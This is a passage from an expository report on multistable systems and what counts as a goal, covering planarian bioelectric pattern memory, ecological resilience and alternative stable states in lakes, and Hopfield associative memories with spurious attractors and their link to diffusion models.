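To explain the proportions, Durant and colleagues propose that a signal normally runs from head to tail and keeps the head-building programme from competing with the tail-building one at the rear wound. Octanol interrupts the signal. The new tail then grows with a head-like voltage, which stops the signal from returning, so the two programmes compete again at the next cut. *Bioelectric memory* models a smaller component, a single cell that can hold either of two resting voltages when it has the right ion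 channels.

Pezzulo, LaPalme and colleagues (2021), in *Bistability of somatic pattern memories*, interpret the cryptic worm through models of memory in the brain. In the 2019 preprint of their article, they suggest that its tissue holds two latent patterns and that an injury brings out one of them, much as people see the duck-rabbit drawing as either a duck or a rabbit but never a blend. This is an analogy, and they give no equations for the worm. They also tested how long a voltage change can last. Worms kept for three days in a drug that depolarises cells were still depolarised one week and three weeks later. In the preprint they also say that the change grew stronger between these two times, but they report no significant difference between the two groups.

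The persistence of two heads is the firmest of these findings, since it held in all 100 cases. There is less evidence for the voltage mechanism. The dye reaches only the outermost layers of cells, and the comparison used cryptic worms that later grew two heads, so it doesn't show how they differed from those that stayed one-headed. About two thirds of the two-headed worms stayed two-headed after receiving the drug, and the model does not explain why.

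Critics of another paper by the group, on worms that had been in space, have questioned how rarely planarians grow two heads spontaneously. In *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration*, the group answers that its records cover many thousands of worms of this species over 17 years, while the critics cite mostly other species. The group says that about 1 cut worm in 15 would have to grow two heads spontaneously for chance to explain the space result. Even that rate, about 7%, would be far too low to explain the 23% among cryptic worms. However, these answers and the worm experiments above all come from one group, so a replication by another lab would add more than a repeat by the same group.

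### Did the goal change?

Durant and colleagues use "target morphology" for the shape that stops regrowth once reached. This is close to a goal in the sense of the earlier sections, and there are at least three ways to describe octanol's effect on it.

The simplest description is that the goal changed from one head to two. It exactly predicts the results for two-headed worms, which for months regrow both heads in water when both are removed. Levin prefers this description. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he describes a set point that experience can rewrite, and compares the worms with deer, whose antlers may grow an extra branch for years where an earlier pair was wounded.

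One can also say that the goal never changed. The worm always followed the rule "build the body that the voltage pattern specifies", and octanol altered the pattern. *Darwin's agential materials* comes close to this view when it says that the same genetic hardware can hold more than one representation of the target. This description makes the same predictions as the first for every cut and every drug. However, any change can be described this way. One could say that the goal of Bedau's bent thermostat had always been "20 degrees, or 25 once a part is bent". Excluding such cases requires a setting that an observer can find and alter separately, and that predicts the outcome of many later disturbances. The worm's voltage pattern partly meets this requirement, since Durant and colleagues measured it and then changed some outcomes by changing it.

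The third description is that the goal was "one head or two" all along. Two-headed worms count against it, because one head would also have met that goal, yet none of the 100 pieces ended up with one head. A defender could reply that each piece goes to the nearer of two acceptable shapes. Testing this would require blocking growth of the second head without changing the voltage pattern, then seeing whether the worm grows a tail instead. The voltage drug doesn't do that, because it changes the pattern itself.

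Cryptic worms look more promising for the disjunctive description, since they end at either shape in steady proportions. But a damaged system that aims at one head and fails a quarter of the time would also produce a steady 25%. The model by Durant and colleagues suggests something like this, because in it the normal worm actively suppresses the competition that the cryptic worm can't. As with Fodor's frog, regular occurrence isn't a reason to include an outcome in the goal.

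### Fast states and slow settings

The first two descriptions are easier to compare in a system with two variables, one fast and one slow:

dx/dt = s − x,  ds/dt = (s − s³)/100.

The fast state x follows the slow setting s, which has stable values at −1 and +1. Suppose both start at +1. After a push to −5, x returns to 0.96 in five time units, and no push on x alone, however large, changes where it ends. But if a push moves s to −0.1, x follows within a few time units, and both then drift slowly towards −1, taking about 300 time units to reach −0.9.

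Over a few units of time, s is nearly constant, so it makes sense to call its value the goal of x, and that goal changes when s does. Over thousands of units, s is just another part of the state, and what stays fixed is the rule that x goes wherever s is. Both descriptions of the worm can therefore be true, each on its own timescale. The anatomy is the fast state, which cutting disturbs and the worm restores. The voltage pattern is the slow setting, which cutting does not change in either ordinary or two-headed worms. It is more useful to say that the goal has changed when predicting what a given piece will grow next week, and to give the rule when explaining how planarians work.

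The one-variable switches lack this separation. In the equation with h, x is both the variable that settles and the only record of where it will settle. A *lac* cell is similar, because being on produces the permease that keeps it on. Such a switch has no separate setting that stores the goal.

Is anything in control of the setting? The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a system in which something is, in his 1952 book *Design for a Brain*. He called it *ultrastable*. Such a system has essential variables, like body temperature in an animal, that must stay within limits. Ordinary feedback handles small disturbances. When an essential variable goes out of bounds, the system changes its own settings at random, and it stops when the variable is back inside. Ashby built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat, whose four connected units had 25 such settings each, or 390,625 combinations.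 (He also used the word "multistable", but in a sense of his own, for a system made of many ultrastable systems joined together.)

Suppose x follows s as before, but s can only be a whole number from −3 to 3. Whenever x settles outside the range from 0.5 to 2.5, the system draws a new s at random. Only 1 and 2 keep x in this range, so the system needs 3.5 draws on average. While s is 1, the system returns x to 1 after every push, so the goal of x is 1. The goal of the search for s is "1 or 2", because both values keep x within the range. An outsider can detect the difference between these two goals by changing s. If s goes from 1 to 2, the system keeps the new value, but if s goes from 1 to −3, the system draws again until s is 1 or 2.

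Two-headed worms stayed two-headed through every round of cutting, and also when they reproduced by splitting in two. Either having two heads doesn't push anything essential out of bounds, or the worm has no mechanism that would search for a better pattern. We can't tell which from the experiments. Either way, they don't show that the number of heads is only a means to a higher goal.

### Identical switches with different pasts

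*Heritable Change Caused by Transient Transcription Errors* describes an experiment in which researchers placed single *lac* cells, some on and some off, in the same medium with TMG at the maintenance level and let each grow into a colony of about a hundred cells. An on cell and an off cell are identical switches in different states. An account that defines goals by a system's present condition can handle this case, because permease is abundant in the on cell and scarce in the off cell, and each tends to stay as it is. The cells' history matters only because it produced this present difference.

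On a selection-history account, the operon's function is whatever it did that helped the two cells' common ancestors reproduce, which was to let them feed on lactose. The operon therefore has the same function in both cells, whatever their state. A cell that is on in TMG makes proteins for using lactose when there is none. Like the frog that swallows a pellet, it gets no food, however reliably it stays on.

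Selection could also have favoured the memory itself. *Is Transcriptional Regulation of Metabolic Pathways an Optimal Strategy for Fitness?* points out that a cell loses some growth when it switches states, so if conditions fluctuate, it may do better to stay in its present state for a while. A mixture of states can also save part of a population from a disaster. If selection favoured hysteresis in the ancestors of *lac* cells for such reasons, staying on would be a function too. But if the later studies are right that lactose itself gives only one stable state, the ancestors had no such memory for selection to favour, and the hysteresis is a by-product of an artificial inducer.

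The accounts disagree more sharply about switches that are identical in structure and present state. A two-headed worm produced by octanol could be identical in every cell to an imagined worm from a species whose ancestors survived because they had two heads. If both were cut, both would regrow two heads. A present-tense account has to give them the same goal, and it is right about what each will do. On the selection-history account, the second worm has succeeded and the first has gone wrong, like Bedau's thermostat with the bent part. But if the first worm's descendants competed with one-headed worms for many generations and won because of the second head, two heads would become their function too, though no single cut or split would mark when that happened.

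The toggle switch allows a version of this that doesn't require evolution. Suppose two cells have switches that are both high, with the same amounts of both repressors. One cell received IPTG yesterday. The other received heat, and its switch then flipped by accident overnight. Both switches will now stay high. The second is in error, but we can learn this only from the record of what was done to it, not from any measurement of either cell.

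## Ecosystems: returning quickly against staying in the same state

Some ecosystems may stay in a new state after the disturbance that put them there has ended, as a genetic switch does after a pulse. In the early 1920s the herring of Lake Erie collapsed under heavy fishing. Catches then fell, but the herring showed no sign of returning to their old numbers. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling discusses this case in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), which distinguishes how well a system returns to its equilibrium from how much disturbance it can absorb before it stops returning.

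Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, distinguishes two kinds of resilience. *Engineering resilience* is how strongly a system near an equilibrium resists disturbance and how quickly it returns to it. *Ecological resilience* is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it shifts into another basin, where different processes control it. In 1973 he had called the first property stability and the second resilience.

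A system can have little stability and a great deal of resilience, or the reverse. The spruce budworm, an insect that destroys balsam fir in eastern Canada, had six outbreaks between the early 1700s and Holling's 1973 article, and was very rare in between. An outbreak kills most of the mature fir but spares much of the spruce and birch. Young fir then grows back and crowds the other trees until the next outbreak. Holling calls this forest highly unstable because the numbers of insects and trees fluctuate widely, and enormously resilient because the same species persist.

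### A fast system that is easy to lose

Both properties appear in one equation:

dx/dt = −kx(1 − x²/w²).

Here x is the distance from an equilibrium at 0. The slope there is −k, so a small displacement shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/k units of time. The system also has equilibria at x = w and x = −w, but the slope at both points is +2k, so they are unstable and form the boundary of the basin. Beyond them x grows without limit. A real ecosystem would settle into some other state, which the equation leaves out.

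| | k = 5, w = 0.5 | k = 0.2, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to undo nine tenths of a push of 0.4 | 0.56 | 11.5 |
| One push of 0.6 | Leaves the basin | Returns |
| Strongest steady pressure it withstands | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| A push of 0.45 in every unit of time, always the same way | Recovers each time | Leaves the basin at the 36th push |

The system with k = 5 recovers from a push of 0.4 about twenty times as fast as the system with k = 0.2. But a single push of more than 0.5 moves the faster system out of its state, while the slower one needs a single push of more than 5. Someone who tested both with only small pushes would miss this difference and think the faster system safer.

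The fast system withstands more steady pressure than the slow one, which reverses their order for a single push. If a constant h is added to the right side of the equation, the system stays in its state only while h is below the greatest speed at which it can move back. This limit is 0.385kw, or 0.96 for the fast system and 0.38 for the slow one. Frequent pushes also favor the fast system, because the slow one has not recovered from one push when the next arrives. The distance w therefore measures resilience to a single sudden push, but not to steady or repeated pressure.

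Holling suggested measuring resilience by the area of the basin and also by how high the lowest point on its rim is above the equilibrium. In the landscape for this equation, that height is kw²/4, or 0.31 for the fast system and 1.25 for the slow one. The slow system's basin is ten times as wide but only four times as deep.

People can also shrink a basin while holding a system close to its equilibrium. Holling describes dry grasslands in east and south Africa where wild herds grazed heavily for short periods and then moved on. The heavy grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, and the pauses favoured grasses that are more productive but do not survive it. Ranchers replaced these bursts with a moderate number of cattle all year round, which always favoured the productive grasses, and yields rose for a while. But with few deep-rooted grasses left, a drought that the grassland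 would once have survived could turn it into shrubland. In the equation's terms, the ranchers kept x near 0 while w was shrinking.

### Which of the two is closer to pursuing a goal

Engineering resilience comes closer to specifying a goal, because measuring it requires naming a state to return to. Holling associates it with engineered devices that immediately correct slight departures from the "performance goal". *Ecological resilience* (United States Geological Survey, 2016) similarly links engineering resilience to performing a specific task consistently and predictably. Ecological resilience requires only that the system stay somewhere in its basin. If staying there were the goal, the target set would be the whole basin, as it is for Flint's bottle cap.

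The speed of return matters less, since a person who walks home has the same goal as one who runs. Ecological resilience is also relevant once someone has named the goal, because it measures how large a disturbance the system can withstand and still reach it. Flint's robustness is a measure of this kind.

Warm-blooded animals show how far the two properties can diverge. They hold their body temperature close to a fixed value but can survive less variation in it than cold-blooded animals can. In data Holling collected, the range of internal temperatures that animals can survive was about 40 degrees for cold-blooded animals on land, 30 for those in water and 20 for warm-blooded ones. Three broad groups that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for Holling's general law that less variability always means less resilience. They do show that a system can keep to a set value very effectively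 and have little room for error if it fails. Birds and mammals regulate their temperature with five overlapping mechanisms, from evaporative cooling to extra metabolic heat, none of which is especially efficient alone.

### Clear lakes and turbid lakes

Shallow lakes are the standard example of an ecosystem with two stable states. In one, the water is clear and plants cover the bottom. In the other, algae make the water cloudy and few plants grow.

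Each state has a feedback that preserves it. Plants take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, hold the mud in place and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae. This keeps the water clear, which lets light reach the plants. In a turbid lake, algae shade the bottom so plants can't grow. Waves and bottom-feeding fish then stir up the bare mud, which makes the water more turbid.

Suppose that plants survive only where turbidity is below 10, and that they halve it. With N units of nutrients, turbidity is N without plants and N/2 with them.

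| Nutrients N | Turbidity with plants | Turbidity without plants | Stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 8 | Clear only |
| 15 | 7.5 | 15 | Clear or turbid |
| 24 | 12 | 24 | Turbid only |

If fertiliser from farms slowly raises N, the plants survive until N reaches 20. They then return on their own only if N falls below 10, which is the hysteresis described in the previous section. When N is between 10 and 20, managers can instead push the lake across the boundary by adding predatory fish, which eat the small fish that eat the grazers. The grazers then multiply and clear the water, and if the plants return, they should keep it clear without further help.

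All the plants in this model die at one critical turbidity. In a lake with a sloping bottom, however, plants in deeper water die first, so the change is more gradual and the hysteresis can shrink or vanish.

#### An experiment on a whole lake

One can test for a second stable state by disturbing a lake heavily, stopping, and seeing whether it returns to its earlier state. An experimental fishery in Windermere, a deep lake in northern England, did roughly this. From 1939 its managers tried to help salmon-like fish by reducing the numbers of perch, which compete with them, and pike, which eat them. Traps caught so many perch that the population fell drastically within three years. Nobody removed perch from the lake's North Basin after 1947, but Holling reported in 1973 that they had shown no tendency to return to their earlier numbers.

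The result is consistent with trapping having moved the perch into another basin of attraction, but it doesn't prove this. The fishery changed the numbers of two species at once, and Holling mentions no untouched lake for comparison, so some other lasting change could have kept perch numbers low. The experiment also concerns perch numbers rather than water clarity, so it doesn't test the model of plants and algae.

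### Do natural ecosystems have alternative stable states?

Ecologists have cited Windermere, among many other cases, as evidence for alternative stable states. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), who favour the theory, concede that field observations can only provide hints. A lake without alternative stable states may still change abruptly, either because its surroundings did or because it responds steeply, but reversibly, to a gradual change. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003) trace some of the disagreement to two uses of the term "alternative stable states". One refers to shifts caused by a change in the populations while conditions stay the same, and the other to shifts caused by a change in conditions. Only the first directly meets this report's definition of a multistable system.

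#### What the experiments found

Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, reviewed 35 experiments that could in principle settle the matter. They accepted four designs:

- raise and lower an outside condition, and see whether the system jumps at different values on the way up and on the way down;
- disturb the system and see whether it fails to recover;
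- start copies of the system in different states and see whether they stay different;
- treat copies identically and see whether chance sends them to different states.

They called a state stable only if it maintained itself through at least one complete turnover, the time it takes for every organism present at the start to be replaced. Without this requirement, a patch of old mussels could be called stable just because the mussels had not died yet.

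| Setting | Alternative stable states | No alternative stable states | Unsuitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Field | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Most of the unsuitable tests were too short. Of the 21 that remained, 13 found alternative stable states, but 10 of these were laboratory experiments. The only conclusive test that varied a condition in both directions used baker's yeast. Among the field cases, Schröder and colleagues mention arctic salt marshes that heavy grazing by geese had changed. The review includes just two experiments on whole ecosystems, both in shallow lakes. One found no alternative stable states and the other was an unsuitable test.

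Schröder and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between laboratory and field results. Field experiments are harder to do well. Laboratory communities are artificial, and constant conditions may let them settle into states that weather and migration would disrupt outdoors. The laboratory species were also mostly small and short-lived. *Biogeomorphic feedback between plant growth and flooding causes alternative stable states* describes a flume experiment with the same limitation. The survival of alfalfa seedlings in an artificial floodplain depended on thresholds in both their growth and the size of the flood, and the amount of vegetation fell into two groups. The experiment shows that this feedback can produce alternative stable states, but not how often it does so on real rivers.

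#### What pooled data found

In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge* (2020), Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues looked for thresholds in a much larger body of data, 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed with the strength of the pressure. If many ecosystems cross a threshold as the pressure rises, their responses should also become more varied and perhaps split into two groups. Only three meta-analyses showed a change in variation consistent with a threshold, and none showed two groups.

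This is weaker evidence against alternative states than it appears. When Hillebrand and colleagues ran their tests on simulated data with known thresholds, moderate noise was enough to hide the thresholds. Two groups of equal size with the same bell-shaped scatter form two humps in a graph only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. For example, if every ecosystem jumps by 1 unit and the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5 or more, the graph has a single hump.

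Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021) argued in a published reply that thresholds differ between ecosystems and may move over time, so pooling data can hide thresholds that exist in individual cases. They added that a manager who ignores partial evidence of a threshold may cause irreversible damage. In their answer, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2021) still disputed that thresholds are everywhere.

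*Special feature*, the introduction to a collection of papers on long-term records, also responds to the meta-analysis. It reports that lake sediments and similar archives show that ecosystems reorganised many times in the past. But these reorganisations followed changes in outside conditions, so they don't establish that two states were possible under the same conditions.

#### Doubts about the standard example

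Evidence from shallow lakes also challenges the theory. Davidson, Sayer, Jeppesen and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, compared nutrients with chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States over periods of one to five years. If there were two stable states, lakes with the same nutrient levels should fall into a clear group and a turbid group, but the researchers found no such groups. When averaged over more than three years, chlorophyll rose predictably with nutrients.

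Averaging over several years could hide two states, since a lake that is clear for three years and turbid for two has an average in between. Davidson and colleagues had first tried their tests on simulated lakes, where the tests reliably detected alternative states when these were present. This answers the objection to the extent that real lakes behave like the simulated ones. Davidson and Sayer also presented sediment records from three shallow lakes at a conference. In all three, decades of gradual biological change came before the plants disappeared, with no clear sign of a sudden shift.

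In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), Graeber, one of the researchers, argues that adding predatory fish can't keep a shallow lake clear in the long term, because the lake has no second stable state to stay in. He says only a lasting reduction in nutrients can do that. He limits the finding to lakes in the temperate zones.

On balance, some ecosystems have alternative stable states, since controlled experiments have produced them, but this can't be assumed of a particular lake or forest. Shallow lakes are the standard example, yet the evidence that they have alternative stable states is weaker than that status suggests. If a lake has only one stable state at each nutrient level, that state shifts as the nutrients change, and there is no choice at a given level between a clear stable state and a turbid one as the goal.

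### Does an ecosystem have a goal?

If a lake does have both a clear and a turbid stable state, as in the model with N = 15, feedback maintains each of them, and nothing in the dynamics makes either state a failure. People who call the clear state "desirable" usually mean that they want to swim there or watch birds. The owner of a carp pond may be content with turbid water. Likewise, shrubland is a loss to a cattle rancher but not to an animal that eats shrubs.

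Some ecologists have nevertheless treated ecosystems as more than collections of organisms. In the early twentieth century, Frederic Clements compared a plant community to an organism that is born, grows and matures. On that view, a mature forest is the goal of the bare field that precedes it, and a fire is an injury. In the 1990s Robert Costanza proposed assessing ecosystem health by vigour, organisation and resilience. But a turbid lake can be highly productive and very hard to clean up, so it may do well on vigour and resilience. The clear lake may do better on organisation if it has more species and more links between them. Which lake is healthier then depends on how much weight people choose to give each quality.

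Self-maintenance is a better argument that ecosystems have goals. Plants clear the water, and the clear water sustains the plants, whereas a marble does nothing to maintain its bowl. But algae and bare mud maintain the turbid state in much the same way, and by the standard of Schröder and colleagues, both states would have to maintain themselves to count as stable. If self-maintenance makes a state a goal, then the clear and turbid states are both goals of the lake. Self-maintenance also seems too weak a condition, because Garson's stick, which is pinned to a rock by the backwash it creates, meets it too.

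Selection history is little help either. Holling cites the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin's comparison of evolution to a game in which the only payoff is to stay in the game. The comparison fits populations, whose members reproduce and pass on their traits, but not lakes, which don't leave offspring that inherit their clarity. The organisms in a lake have interests, but these conflict, since clear water is good for the plants and turbid water is good for the algae that shade them out. In Okasha's terms, a lake lacks unity of purpose, even more plainly than the ant that carries a fluke.

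Resilience can be good or bad for people, so it can't replace clear or turbid water as the goal. The more resilient a turbid lake is, for example, the harder it is to restore. Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* traces the use of resilience as a norm for critical systems to Holling's 1973 article.

People who manage the lake bring a goal to it. If they measure its clarity and keep cutting nutrients until the plants return, the lake and its managers together form a system that moves towards clear water, like Flint's valley with a robot that carries the ball to B. The turbid state is no longer an attractor of this larger system, as long as the managers can change it and don't give up.

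The managers must still decide what counts as good enough. Lade and colleagues list several possible standards, including past variability, the services an ecosystem provides and expert judgement. Hillebrand and colleagues reply that political power will influence where the limits are set. The standard can also drift over time. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns that small losses can add up to "a shift in the perception of what a healthy ecosystem looks like". Managers who have only known a slightly turbid lake may aim for that state and stop work when the lake reaches it.

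## Associative memories: stored states and stable states nobody stored

In an *associative memory*, unlike in a lake, someone chooses some of the stable states in advance, and each one stands for an item to remember. Given part of an item, or a damaged copy, the memory settles into the stored item that resembles it most. Such memories usually also have stable states that nobody stored, which makes the goal harder to name.

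The best-known design comes from the physicist John Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). Hopfield wanted a memory that could find the full reference to a 1941 physics article from "& Wannier, (1941)", or even from the misspelling "Vannier". He pointed out that a particle with friction in a well with two minima already works this way. A useful memory also needs a method for making any chosen set of states stable, which his network provides.

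### How the network recalls

A Hopfield network has N units, each in state +1 or −1. (Hopfield's own units were 0 and 1, but ±1 keeps the arithmetic simpler.) A pattern ξ is a list of N signs. To store several patterns, set the weight of the connection between units i and j to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ,

where the sum runs over the patterns, and leave out connections from a unit to itself. Two units that agree in most patterns then have a positive weight between them. This follows the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that connections grow stronger between nerve cells that are active together.

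The network recalls a pattern by starting with its units set to the cue and updating them one at a time in random order. Unit i receives a *field* hᵢ = Σ JᵢⱼSⱼ from the others, where Sⱼ is the state of unit j, and takes the sign of this field. The network is in a stable state when every unit has the same sign as its field.

Hopfield showed that it always reaches such a state by defining an energy,

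E = −½ Σ JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

The terms that involve unit k add up to −Sₖhₖ, and hₖ doesn't depend on Sₖ. A unit flips only if its state and its field have opposite signs, so this part of the energy goes from +|hₖ| to −|hₖ| and the rest stays the same. Every flip therefore lowers E by 2|hₖ|. Since there are only 2ᴺ states, the flips must stop, and the network comes to rest in a local minimum, as the particle does in its well. The argument holds only if the weights are the same in both directions and the units update one at a time. If all units update at once, the network may end in a cycle of two states instead, as *Synthesis of Hopfield Neural Network* (2026) notes.

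### Eight units and three patterns

Take eight units and store three patterns:

- P = (+ + + + + + − −)
- Q = (+ + + + − − + +)
- R = (+ + − − + + + +)

The *overlap* m of a state with a pattern is the share of units that agree with it minus the share that disagree. P, Q and R have zero overlap with one another. In terms of a state's overlaps with the three patterns, the field and the energy are

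hᵢ = m_P Pᵢ + m_Q Qᵢ + m_R Rᵢ − (3/8)Sᵢ,  E = 1.5 − 4(m_P² + m_Q² + m_R²).

The terms 3/8 and 1.5 correct for the missing self-connections.

| State | Overlaps with P, Q, R | Field holding each unit in place | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 0, 0 | 5/8 | −2.5 |
| Q | 0, 1, 0 | 5/8 | −2.5 |
| R | 0, 0, 1 | 5/8 | −2.5 |
| (+ + + + + + + +) | ½, ½, ½ | 9/8 on the first two units, 1/8 on the others | −1.5 |

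The all-plus state is stable although nobody stored it, which makes it a *spurious attractor*. Each unit has the same sign in this state as it has in most of P, Q and R.

Of all 256 states, 14 are stable. Six are P, Q, R and their reverses. The reverses are stable because the energy contains only products of two units, so reversing every unit leaves it unchanged. The other eight have energy −1.5, and each is a majority vote of P, Q and R with none, some or all of them reversed. From a random start, the network ends at one of these eight about 51% of the time.

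This network is also too small to correct errors well. If the last unit of P is wrong, the state is one flip away from both P and all-plus, so the result depends on which of the last two units updates first. Strictly speaking, P is stable but not an attractor, because some of its nearest neighbours can lead to other states.

Larger networks do better. Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units and ran it from random starting states. About 85% of the runs ended at a stored pattern or its reverse, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in "stable states of no obvious meaning". When the starting state differed from the nearest stored pattern in five units or fewer, the network reached that pattern more than 90% of the time.

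### Why three patterns can blend and two cannot

In a large network that stores a few random patterns, the majority vote of any three of them is also a stable state. All three patterns agree on a quarter of the units, and exactly two agree on the rest. Each pattern therefore matches the majority on three quarters of the units, which gives it an overlap of ¾ − ¼ = ½. The field on unit i is then ½(Pᵢ + Qᵢ + Rᵢ). Three signs can't add up to zero, so the field always has the sign of the majority, and every unit keeps its value.

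Two random patterns agree on only half of the units, and on the other half they push in opposite directions. If the state matches P on slightly more of these units than it matches Q, then m_P is larger than m_Q, and the field on each of them is about (m_P − m_Q)Pᵢ. This pushes them all towards P, and the network ends there. If the balance is exact, only the self-connection term, −(2/N)Sᵢ, remains, which flips the next of these units to update and breaks the balance. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the general rule that these blends, or *mixture states*, combine an odd number of patterns or their reverses.

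Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, describe such a mixture in words. A network stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", with black and white as opposite patterns. It then has a further stable state, "Walter, grey", because two of the three memories contain Walter, while black and white cancel and leave grey. Hopfield and his colleagues call such associations illogical but perhaps plausible, since they come from correlations among the real memories.

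### Capacity, and states that resemble nothing stored

The limit on how many patterns a network can hold is a limit on the *load*, the number of patterns per unit. The pattern being recalled contributes 1 to each unit's field, and every other pattern adds a small random amount. The sum of these random amounts has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the load. At a load of 0.138 the standard deviation is 0.37, and about 0.4% of the units have a field of the wrong sign. When these units flip, they weaken the recalled pattern and can make other units flip, which *Learning About Learning* (2026) describes as an avalanche.

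*Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) calculates how many random patterns a very large network can store before an avalanche of errors ruins recall.

| Load | Stored patterns | Mixtures of three |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Stable, with the lowest energy | Stable |
| 0.03 to 0.051 | Stable, with the lowest energy | Not stable |
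| 0.051 to 0.138 | Stable, but other states have lower energy | Not stable |
| Above 0.138 | Not stable | Not stable |

Just below the limit of 0.138, recall still gets all but about 1.5% of the units right, and then it fails abruptly. (The eight-unit network has a load of 0.375 and holds its patterns only because they have no overlap at all.)

The states with lower energy in the third row are *spin-glass states*, named after magnetic alloys in which conflicting forces freeze the spins in a disordered arrangement. They exist at every load and have no sizeable overlap with any stored pattern, so Amit and colleagues call them truly "spurious". At loads between 0.051 and 0.138, the network works as a memory even though its lowest-energy states are not stored patterns. The lowest energy is therefore no better than the largest basin for identifying the goal.

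Mixtures need a lighter load, but there can be very many of them. A network with 1,000 units and 20 patterns has a load of 0.02. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of the patterns, and each of the three can be reversed or not, which gives 9,120 mixtures of three. They matter less in practice than one might expect from their number. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (2026) points out that a mixture requires a large overlap with several memories at once. If the cue is a randomly damaged copy of one memory, the chance that it lies in the basin of a mixture vanishes as the network grows.

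### Ways to remove spurious states

Some noise helps by making mixtures unstable while stored patterns remain stable. Suppose each unit usually follows its field but sometimes goes against it, with the probability set by a temperature T. According to *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985), a network with few patterns keeps its memories up to T = 1, but mixtures are stable only below about T = 0.46. Mixtures are less stable because three quarters of the units in a mixture of three patterns have a field of only ½, compared with 1 in a stored pattern. At T = 0.7 no mixture is stable, and about 9% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong at any moment. Lowering the temperature afterwards corrects them.

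*Unlearning* changes the weights instead. Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison had suggested that dreaming sleep removes unwanted associations, and Hopfield and colleagues tried a similar process in their network. They started it from a random state, let it settle at a state f, and subtracted εfᵢfⱼ from the weight between units i and j, which reverses the storage rule. They did this many times with ε = 0.01 in a network of 32 units and five memories. At first, some memories attracted three times as many random starts as others. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4, and fewer starts ended in spurious states.

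The procedure needs no list of the real memories and weakens every state it reaches, stored or not. The eight-unit network shows why it can still remove an unstored state before a stored one. Each unlearning step on a stable state reduces the field that holds each of its units by 7ε/8. With ε = 0.01, the unstored all-plus state, whose weakest fields are 1/8, becomes unstable after 15 steps. The stored state P has fields of 5/8 and would survive 71. Hopfield and colleagues warn that too much unlearning eventually destroys the memories as well.

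Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, analysed a version of unlearning that doesn't require the network to settle. It subtracts the high-temperature correlations between units, which should reflect spurious states far more than stored ones. Their theory agreed well with simulations and supports the view that unlearning raises capacity by suppressing spurious states.

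A more drastic remedy replaces the energy. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, reviews *dense associative memories*, also known as modern Hopfield networks. Their energy is

E = −Σ F(ξ · S),

where ξ · S is the number of units that agree with a pattern minus the number that disagree. If F is the square, this is the classical network. A steeper F gives more weight to one close match than to several partial ones. For the all-plus state the three values of ξ · S are 4, 4 and 4, and if the last unit flips they become 6, 2 and 2. The sum of squares falls from 48 to 44, so the energy would rise and the unit stays. The sum of fourth powers rises from 768 to 1,328, so with that energy the unit flips. All eight mixtures disappear in the same way, and P, Q, R and their reverses are the only stable states left.

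With F(x) = xⁿ, the number of patterns the network can store grows as Nⁿ⁻¹, and with an exponential F it grows exponentially. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* reports that noise gives networks with n > 2 an additional attractor that has no overlap with any memory. This attractor shrinks away as the temperature approaches zero, and the classical network doesn't have it.

Blends can also be useful. In one modern version, the units take continuous values, and each update replaces the state with an average of the memories, weighted toward those most like the current state. Pham explains that this is the same calculation as attention, which Transformer models use to combine information from different parts of a text. The network settles at a single pattern, an average of several similar patterns, or an average of all of them, depending on how steeply the weights favour close matches.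 An average of several handwritten sevens is a good result for someone who wants to identify the digit, even though it fails to recall any one of them.

### When a spurious state becomes an invention

With continuous values, even two memories can blend. Put memories at −1 and +1 on a line and define

E(x) = −(1/β) log(e^(−β(x−1)²) + e^(−β(x+1)²)).

If β is above 0.5, there are two valleys, and at β = 2 they lie within 0.001 of the memories. If β is below 0.5, there is a single valley at 0, halfway between the two memories. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, use two memories that share one valley as their simplest example of a spurious state.

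They do so because the same formula describes an idealised *diffusion model*, a program that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If the model has learned its training images perfectly, each step follows the slope of this energy, where the images are the memories and the remaining noise corresponds to 1/β. As the noise goes to zero, each image has its own valley, and the model can only reproduce those images. It can generate a new image only if it has stored the training images imperfectly. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, treat generalization as a failure to store all the data points.

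Pham and colleagues first trained small models on points from a circle. With two points, the energy had minima at those points. With nine, new minima appeared where there was no data, and with 1,000, the low-energy region formed a continuous ring. They then trained models on four sets of pictures, with 38 training set sizes for each, and sorted the outputs by looking for near-duplicates.

| Type of output | Duplicate in the training set | Duplicate among other outputs |
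|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalised | No | No |

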